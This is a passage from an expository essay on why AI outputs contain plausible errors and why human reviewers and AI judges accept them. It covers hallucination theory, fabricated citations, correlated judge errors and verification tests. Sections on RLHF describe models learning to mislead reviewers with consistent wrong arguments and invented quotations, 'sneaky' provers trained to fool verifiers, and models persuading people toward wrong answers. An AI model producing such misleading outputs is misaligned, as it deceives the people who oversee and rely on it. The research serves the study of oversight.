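These errors matter more in medicine, where one finding can separate a common illness from a dangerous one. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,383 pairs of written cases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the patient's story but replaces the deciding findings, so the right diagnosis is a different disease.

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. For the altered versions of those cases, it repeated the original diagnosis 51.9% of the time, gave the right new one 29.1% of the time, and named some other disease in the rest. The repetition rate was 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Errors were especially common for diseases such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which share symptoms with more common conditions such as anxiety and flu. In more than a third of its errors, GPT-5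 ignored the deciding symptoms completely.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable and much of each altered story still fitted the first disease. A model could therefore repeat its diagnosis because it weighed mixed evidence badly, rather than because it had a strong expectation. A language model also rewrote the findings, although four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1% of them. The study shows that the models respond too little to decisive findings, but its rates do not apply to ordinary patients.

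### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

In all of these cases, the model received the information it needed. For an arbitrary fact, it may have only the form of the answer to go on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. All three replies were valid dates in the requested format, but knowledge of other people's birthdays could not have helped the model choose the right one.

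Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors follow from the way developers train base models, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Their central idea is that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. They imagine a test made up half of statements from the training text and half of plausible false statements picked at random. A base model can take this test if it accepts every statement to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The researchers prove that

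err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are false, err_iiv is the share of test statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration* as the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text.

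The proof is short. Because half of the test statements are true and half are false, 2 × err_iiv equals the share of false statements that the model accepts plus the share of training text that it rejects.

1. Each accepted false statement has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of false statements accepted is no larger than the probability that the model produces one of them.
2. By the definition of δ, the share of training text rejected is at most δ more than the probability that the model produces a statement below the threshold.
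3. A statement below the threshold is either false or valid, and all the valid ones together have a probability of at most |V|/|E|.

Adding these up shows that 2 × err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the inequality.

Suppose a model has learned that everyone has a birthday but not any of the dates, so it gives all 365 dates the same probability for each person. Every statement then falls just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all and is wrong on half the test. There are 364 false dates for each true one, and δ is zero, so the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

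A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be close to 1, because the training text rarely contains that reply. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is not zero, the model can predict its training text better by raising or lowering the probability of all the statements above the threshold.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many arbitrary facts a base model will get wrong. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text belong to people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of later birthday questions should concern people whose birthday never appeared. A calibrated base model that answers these questions will get nearly all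 of them wrong.

The theorem behind this estimate subtracts several corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this correction is about 0.12, so for a rate of 20% the guaranteed minimum error rate would be below 8%. With 100 million, the correction is about 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum is close to the estimate.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

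Developers could use post-training to teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under this rule, even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

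Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses nine points with a target of 90% and three with a target of 75%, although the paper mistakenly gives the 75% penalty as two.

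The argument shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much benchmark scoring shapes models. Developers also use other rewards, including human preferences that favour familiar answers. Testing the explanation would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing how often they guess.

Penalties also help only if a model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 how confident they were in their answers about altered images. The models' average stated confidence was 91%, but only 18% of their answers were right. A confidence target of 75% would therefore have stopped few of the wrong answers. Penalties are better suited to questions about birthdays, where a model may have some sign that it lacks the fact, than to questions about altered images, where models give the usual answer with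 high confidence.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The inequality applies to calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no computable model can avoid hallucination. For their first theorem, they take any list of models that a program can generate and a list of all possible questions. They define the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once.

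The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Mohsin and colleagues count every output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". They also choose the truth after fixing the models, so that each one fails. Their theorem shows that no listed model is right under every possible truth, but that is no reason to expect errors on the questions people actually ask. Kalai and colleagues' result is more useful for predicting errors, because it relates the error rate to something developers could measure in the training text.

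### Fabricated references

Like birthdays, references have a regular form but arbitrary content. Authors, title, journal and year follow strict conventions, but no rule determines which combinations exist. Walters and Wilder checked 636 references that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced on 42 topics, and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), false references often combined real authors with invented titles. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that false references always named real journals, and that 18% of them included a hyperlink, compared with 5% of real ones. Readers who relied on a familiar author and journal, or on a link, could therefore have accepted false references as real.

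Models do worse on less familiar subjects, as the argument about rare facts predicts. Mugaanyi and colleagues checked 3,451 references from four models and found that more than 80% of those given for questions about lower-income countries were false. Models also favor well-known papers when the references they suggest are real. In another experiment, researchers removed citation details from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest sources. About two-thirds of the suggestions were real, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the sources the papers had cited.

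All of these are older models, and a newer one that searches a database can check a reference before giving it. Even so, fabricated references in published papers have become more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises two large counts:

- Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.
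- Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 147,000 hallucinated references appeared during 2025 in four collections of papers.

Both studies covered about 2.5 million papers, but their totals are far apart. Topaz and colleagues counted the cases they found, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total, and the two studies searched different literature. Both found a rise, so the trend is more certain than the total.

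Smaller audits found the same trend. At three leading conferences on language technology, the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) manually checked 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers and confirmed 30 as fabricated. At SIGCSE TS, the largest conference in its results, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. A few careless papers can greatly change counts this small, and seven of the 30 fabricated references came from a single paper at another conference.

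Searching for the title will expose most invented references, but checking whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for requires reading the paper.

### Proofs with a missing step

An informal mathematical proof also has a regular form, with definitions, a construction, and a claim that the result follows "by construction". A text can have this form even if one step is false. If one step in a 20-step proof is wrong, a reader who checks three steps at random will miss the error 85% of the time.

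Mohsin and colleagues' second theorem shows how small such an error can be. It states that the truth can be chosen so that every model on the list is wrong infinitely often, not just once. The proof numbers the models and questions from 0. For each question k, it picks one model and makes the true answer differ from that model's answer, so it has to pick every model infinitely often.

For question k, the proof picks the model numbered k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. Since k is smaller than k + 1, the remainder is always k, so each model comes up exactly once, not infinitely often as stated in the proof. The argument therefore proves only the first theorem again.

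The mistake is easy to fix. Picking the models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on returns to each model infinitely often, so the theorem is true. Testing only the conclusion would therefore not reveal the mistake, but a computer check of a fully formal version of the proof would have stopped at the faulty step.

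## Why human reviewers and AI judges accept these errors

Someone who checks only a few steps of a proof will sometimes approve a false one. Whether their approval should reassure others depends on how often they approve correct proofs compared with false ones. Plausible errors bring these two rates closer together, which makes approval less reassuring.

### What an approval is worth

By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that an output is right by

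P(approved | right) / P(approved | wrong)

The denominator is the *false-acceptance rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer approves. If the ratio is 1, the reviewer approves right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so an approval gives no information about whether an output is right.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer approves 90% of the right ones, or 810. If 41% of the wrong ones also pass, 4.8% of the 851 approved outputs are wrong. If 65% pass, 7.4% of the 875 approved outputs are wrong. Without review, 10% would be wrong.

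| False-acceptance rate | Approval ratio | Wrong share of approved outputs if 10% were wrong before review | Wrong share if 50% were wrong before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 2.2 | 4.8% | 31% |
| 65% | 1.4 | 7.4% | 42% |

The last column matters because a regularity prior concentrates its errors in unusual cases. A reviewer who does well enough on an ordinary batch can pass many errors in a batch of unusual cases, even with the same approval ratio.

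### Training a model on human approval

The rates of 41% and 65% come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a *reward model* to imitate people's ratings and then adjusts a language model to score well with that reward model. The experiment used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, one for reading and one for programming.

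In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

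People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long, too long to read in that time. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False-acceptance rate, before and after |
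|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three rows. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, false acceptance rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. After training, the reviewers in the first row were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

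Training changed the model's outputs. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics fitted the claim. Carelessness doesn't explain why reviewers accepted these errors, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

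After training, the model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that reviewers look for first. One of them passed only 32.6% of the benchmark's tests but passed all three tests that the reviewers wrote. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its structure was clear enough for reviewers to see that it had missed a condition.

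When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of imitated approval, correctness went up and false acceptance rose much less. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, so reviewers tended to answer that they were unsure. The increase in misleading outputs therefore came mainly from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the experiment

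*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines that paper's code and argues that the training was unrealistic. The software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the story, so they could score an argument only on how it sounded, and a model trained this way could learn to be persuasive but not to be right.

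They reran the version with general preferences using a newer model (Llama 3.1), the full stories and some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup the reward had risen without any gain in accuracy. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened stories don't fully explain the original result.

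Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was part of the design, because real reviewers can't check everything either. The published paper doesn't mention this. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

Still, people with access to the full passage approved many more wrong answers after the training. The experiment shows what can happen when training rewards answers for how they sound without checking whether they are true. It does not measure how much ordinary training, in which the models can see the relevant text, raises false acceptance.

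Experiments with stronger models have mostly tested deliberate persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answered questions while a persuader steered them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. The odds of a correct answer were about 4.6 times higher with truthful than with deceptive persuasion when the persuader was a language model, and about 2.5 times higher when the persuader was human. The models were following instructions, so the experiment measures how well they can mislead people, not whether training on approval teaches them to do it unasked.

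### Fluency, familiarity and time

Psychologists use *fluency* to mean how easily someone takes in information. Trusting fluent text is often reasonable, since careful writers usually write clearly and familiar claims have usually survived some scrutiny. This habit works like a regularity prior in the reader. It saves effort on most texts but fails when a smooth, familiar text is false. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, long or consistent with the reader's own views.

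A word can also seem to fit because it belongs to the topic. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 experiment by Metusalem and colleagues in which people read about a narrator who gets into an art museum after waiting in a long ____. The expected word is "line". Neither "painting" nor "toothbrush" makes sense, and people almost never suggest either. Yet as they read, people anticipate "painting" more strongly than "toothbrush", apparently because paintings belong in museums.

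People can overrule this kind of expectation when they stop to think. In a 2000 study, Glenberg and Robertson asked how sensible it would be for a camper without a pillow to fill an old sweater with various things. Participants rated leaves as much more sensible than water, although stuffing a sweater with leaves is unusual. A quick reading can therefore give a different result from a considered judgement, and people with limited time are more likely to rely on the quick reading.

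Reviewers also choose how much time to spend. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people who expect fewer errors check less. Suppose that each minute of checking finds half the remaining errors, and that a reviewer stops when they expect only 1% of outputs to still contain an error. If 16% of the outputs are wrong initially, checking takes four minutes per output. If a better AI model lowers the error rate to 4%, checking takes two. The reviewer saves time, but the approved work is no more reliable than before.

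A reviewer who trusts the outputs too much does worse. Someone who believes the error rate is 4% when it is 16% will stop after two minutes and let 4% through. The paper tests the effect of excessive trust on AI reviewers, not people, and the exact results depend on how quickly checking uncovers errors. But the model shows how fluent text could cause harm even if reviewers who examine it closely always catch the errors, because its fluency can lead them to think a close examination isn't worth the time.

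### A model trained to write convincing wrong solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes training a model to produce plausible errors. A large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller one, the *verifier*, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in its "sneaky" role, for incorrect ones that the verifier scored highly. The researchers repeated the process in rounds, each time training a new verifier on examples that included the prover's latest sneaky solutions.

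Early sneaky solutions were full of obvious mistakes and irrelevant remarks. Later ones tended to contain a single small error in otherwise sound working. In one example, two flatmates are splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution's only error is giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and concludes that each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

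People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds, but this result comes from a flawed pilot study. Ten people judged solutions with a one-minute limit and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could have made the later solutions seem harder, or practice could have made them seem easier. GPT-4's ratings of short portions of each solution are better evidence that the errors became more localised. The average portion improved from round to round, but the worst portion in each solution remained very poor.

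The main human study gave 75 participants 45 seconds to judge each solution. It compared solutions from the helpful prover with those from a model trained only to get the right answer. The correctness-only model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. Rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to sound convincing, but also any incentive to make solutions easy to check. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge as training went on. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the original model's and correct much more often, though less often than the correctness-only model's.

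### AI judges that approve too much

Developers now use language models to check far more outputs than people could, and these AI judges often make the same kind of mistake as a hurried reader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, reports that one language model approved 33.6% of wrong solutions to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It was therefore only about 2.5 times as likely to approve a right solution as a wrong one.

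Other tasks show the same lean:

- In *OSReward* (2026), AI judges decided from screenshots whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. On an external benchmark, 88% of their errors were false acceptances. For tasks longer than 16 steps, the false-acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37%, because the last five screenshots could not show whether the agent had done everything.
- In *Verification Mirage* (2026), vision-language models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was incorrect than when it was correct.

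The judges of computer tasks and the medical models accepted errors for different reasons. The judges had too little evidence to determine the outcome, as in an inverse problem, so they assumed success. The medical models could see the whole image, but whatever led a model to its wrong answer was still present when it checked that answer.

### Judges that share the model's errors

A different model used as the judge may still accept these errors, because models trained on similar text tend to make the same ones. For example, five of them invented the same 104 package names.

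Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that were both right would then count as sharing an error.

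Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and, where known, architecture. A better judge therefore makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are more likely to match another good model's.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, grading the others against its own answers. Models less accurate than the judge usually scored too high, because the judge marked their shared errors as correct. More accurate models scored too low, because the judge marked them wrong whenever they correctly answered a question it had gotten wrong.

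A related study, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of resemblance has to remove this effect. The standard approach is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers' own version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.

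Nine AI judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

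Accuracy also raised the scores, more so with the more capable judges. The scores therefore reflected both correctness and resemblance, and someone comparing two models by such a score can't tell how much of the gap comes from each.

### Why adding judges helps so little

If judges made independent errors, a majority vote among several would be very reliable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the correlation between their errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

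n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n_eff is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could not raise n_eff above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

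Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" were reasonable minority opinions. But questions with a definite answer can show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting doesn't show which one.

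Choosing judges from different companies helps less than their lower correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two judges both accept a false claim as

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' false-acceptance rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the effect of correlation. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each judge's false-acceptance rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

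The researchers tested 15 open models from five families, mainly by training linear probes to read a verdict from each model's internal values. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

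### Low surprise is weak evidence

A developer can also check a text using the probability a language model assigns to each sentence, without asking the model for a verdict. The negative logarithm of this probability is called *surprise*. If the developer treats surprising sentences as suspect and unsurprising ones as probably sound, the check can pass typical errors and reject unusual truths, like the filter for improbable outputs that Rathkopf discussed.

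Michaelov and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. In one pair, a cure for a disease is discovered by either "the guest" or "the medication". A guest could discover a cure, though it's unlikely. A medication can't, even though "medication" fits the topic and "guest" doesn't. A model passed if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability.

On pairs like this, every model, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, performed at or below chance in both English and Mandarin. The models did much better when the possible sentence was also typical, as when a doctor discovered the cure. Low surprise therefore helped identify the possible sentence in ordinary cases, but it was useless or misleading when an unusual but possible sentence was paired with an impossible one that sounded familiar.

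The researchers tracked Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters throughout training. None rose above chance on these pairs, and the larger ones if anything got worse as they were trained on more text.

The test used only 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones, and in every impossible sentence a lifeless object did something that only a living being can do. The models were base models, and nobody asked them whether the events were possible. A modern assistant would probably answer that question correctly. The result is a reason not to use raw probability as a substitute for asking, but it doesn't show that the models lack the knowledge to answer.

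### Judges that do help

Some judges have a much higher approval ratio than those described so far. *Checking the Checkers* also reports on AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score mathematical solutions, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of right ones, a ratio of about 30. In the batch of 1,000 outputs with 100 wrong, about 0.4% of the outputs it approved would be wrong, compared with 4.3% for the general language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions. But it would also discard about 353 of the 900 right outputs. The results for the two judges come from different tests, and researchers made the wrong solutions in AceMath's test by corrupting existing ones. Such errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes naturally.

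Training a judge on attempts to fool it can help too. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers from each round, and the later verifiers generally took longer to fool. Verifiers trained with one hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, within the training steps allowed. Those with one thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks for several more rounds.

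A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that is similar to it, though poorly chosen training settings could also be the cause. They had correct answers for all their training problems, but developers often lack such answers for harder tasks.

Disagreement between judges can be more informative than agreement. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which solutions that verifiers disagreed about were usually wrong. A developer could send such cases to a person, but this would not catch errors that every judge accepts.

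Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some of those shared errors without an answer key. They give two judges a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both judges do this, they share an error. Suppose both judges accept the false claim in 10 pairs. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those pairs, the check finds those 6 shared errors. It can't confirm the other 4, because at least one judge rejected the true claim in each.

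One detector was trained to pick out false claims among those that two judges had accepted. On the kinds of claim it had been trained on, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On new datasets, that fell to between 64% and 66%.

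## Tests that do not rely on how the output looks

People and AI judges accept plausible errors because the output alone gives them little reason to object. Stronger tests add information from a source outside the output, such as another measurement, a case the tester has altered in a known way, a running program, a proof that a computer can check, or errors the tester planted.

### Holding back a measurement

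An output can fit the measurements used to produce it perfectly and still be wrong in the null space. Researchers can test it more strictly by holding out some of the data. They reconstruct the object from the rest, use the forward model to predict the missing readings, and compare the predictions with what the instrument recorded. If the gap is much larger than the noise, either the reconstruction or the forward model is wrong. Protein crystallographers routinely fit a structure to most of their X-ray data and report how well it predicts a small, randomly chosen share that they held out.

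The held-back data must contain information that the method's input lacks. In the two-number example, a method returns (5, 5) when given only the total, 10. This pair predicts a difference of 0, so a held-back reading of 6 from the second instrument, which measures the difference, reveals the error. A held-back second reading of the total would not reveal it, because 5 and 5 do add up to 10.

Hospitals sometimes already have suitable data, such as the other sequences that ruled out lesions in the Deep Resolve Boost study. Otherwise the test requires extra scan time, or reduces image quality somewhat because the method has less data to work with. The test is also no longer independent if developers keep adjusting a method until it predicts the held-back readings well. If a fast scan skipped some frequencies, there are no readings of them to hold back.

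### Estimating how much a measurement leaves open

Even without new data, researchers can estimate how different the possible objects are. Iagaru and colleagues do this with a forward model, a noise limit and a collection of realistic objects:

1. Apply the forward model to every object in the collection.
2. Keep the objects whose simulated measurements match the real one to within the noise.
3. Find the two remaining objects that differ most in the region of interest.

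The procedure keeps the objects in the collection that match the measurement and finds the two that are furthest apart. Any method gives the same answer for both, so its answer must be wrong by at least half the distance between them for one of the two. Suppose the collection contains (9, 1), (6, 4), (5, 5) and (7, 2), and the instrument reads a total of 10. The procedure discards (7, 2), which totals 9, and finds that (9, 1) and (5, 5) are furthest apart, at a distance of about 5.7. Any single answer is therefore at least 2.8 from one of them.

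The true diameter in this example is 14.1, so the estimate is much too low. It can never be too high, and Iagaru and colleagues prove that it approaches the true value as the collection grows, provided the sampling reaches every kind of realistic object. So a large estimate means the measurement is ambiguous, but a small one doesn't rule out ambiguity. If no object in the collection matches, the test gives no result.

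That is what happened in the search of brain scans described earlier. The researchers instead made 2,000 pairs by replacing the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, with one from another scan and removing the part of the change that the fast scan would record. They kept 1,686 pairs after checking how well the measurements matched. For each pair, they took the larger of the U-Net's errors on the two images. This error was rarely as low as the theoretical minimum but usually of the same order of magnitude. Sometimes it exceeded the distance between the two images, because the network had produced a ventricle that matched neither.

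The search had more to compare in a set of satellite images, where the task was to sharpen pictures from Sentinel-2, a European Earth-observation mission, so that each pixel covered 2.5 metres instead of 10. The set had only 179 pairs of images, too few to expect whole images to match, so the researchers cut them into more than 160,000 small patches. For many blurred patches, the search found sharp patches that fitted equally well but looked quite different. One result placed farmland in the middle of a forest. The researchers acknowledge that this is unlikely, but the search treats each patch separately and can't use its surroundings to rule it out.

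On these patches, a diffusion model's errors were close to the theoretical minimum. Iagaru and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was returning something near the middle of the possible answers instead of a single sharp one.

### Testing one detail

A radiologist usually wants to know about one particular spot. For linear instruments, Iagaru and colleagues offer a second procedure that tests a single detail without the ground truth:

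1. Check that the reconstruction reproduces the measurements to within the noise. If it doesn't, it is already wrong.
2. Choose an alternative from another image, such as normal tissue to replace a suspected lesion, and place it over the detail.
3. Remove the part of this change that the instrument would have recorded, and blend the edges.
4. Inspect the edited image.

If the edited image is realistic and means something different, the measurements can't distinguish it from the original. If the edit makes the image unrealistic or leaves the original detail recognisable, the measurements support the original over that particular edit.

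In one satellite image, the researchers replaced buildings in good condition with ones in poor condition. The result was realistic, so no method could have determined the buildings' condition from the blurred picture alone. When they tried to remove a group of houses from another image, the houses only became blurred. Any method that fits the measurements must therefore show something similar there, so the user can trust that part of the picture.

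The procedure tests only the alternatives someone thinks to try, and each one takes manual work. The user also needs the raw measurements and the forward model, which may not be available for a commercial product. A person still has to judge whether the edited image is realistic, so appearance somewhat influences the result. If the measurements fit both versions, the original detail may still be real.

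### Samples that agree

Many generative methods can produce several outputs from one measurement. Differences between these outputs are a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are correct, because every sample comes from the same prior and the same data. For example, a model that has learned only about pairs of equal numbers will return (5, 5) every time it is given a total of 10, whatever the true pair is.

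Iagaru and colleagues show that an error can be stable under noise. They trained a network to sharpen small pictures of handwritten digits but left out every 1, 3 and 4. The network turned one 4 into a 9. They then simulated blurred pictures of this false 9 with 50 different patterns of noise and ran the network on each. All 50 outputs, and the original one, were closer to the 9 than to the 4 in the region where the two digits differ. A second false digit was just as stable.

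Varied samples may also all be wrong. For some satellite images, the diffusion model's 11 reconstructions showed various details, none of which matched the true image.

### Changing the evidence

A *counterfactual test* changes the evidence so that the right answer must change, and then checks whether the output does. The tester should:

1. Start with a case that the model gets right.
2. Make a change that alters the right answer, and confirm the new answer independently.
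3. Write down the expected change in the output before running the model.
4. Run the model and record whether its output stayed the same, changed as expected or changed in some other way.

Some outputs change for no good reason, so the tester also needs edits to the input that should make no difference. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 100 patients from their notes. Altering the deciding symptom changes 40 diagnoses, and altering only the patient's name changes 5. About 35 of the 40 changes are therefore probably responses to the symptom. The 60 unchanged diagnoses are the clearest failures, but some of the 40 new diagnoses may also be wrong.

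This method can reveal weaknesses that ordinary accuracy does not show, as CounterCount did for models that answer questions about pictures. The main drawback is the work needed to establish the new right answers. For MedEinst, physicians had to check many of the altered medical cases by hand.

An unchanged output is a failure only if the right answer changed. This was doubtful for some of the altered proteins, whose ligands might really have stayed in place.

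The change must also appear in the model's input. The cyst that Iagaru and colleagues added to a brain image barely did, because they had removed the part of it that the fast scan would have recorded. The network's unchanged output therefore shows a limit of the scan, which a better network could have done little about. The four-legged parrot's extra legs, however, were plainly visible in the input.

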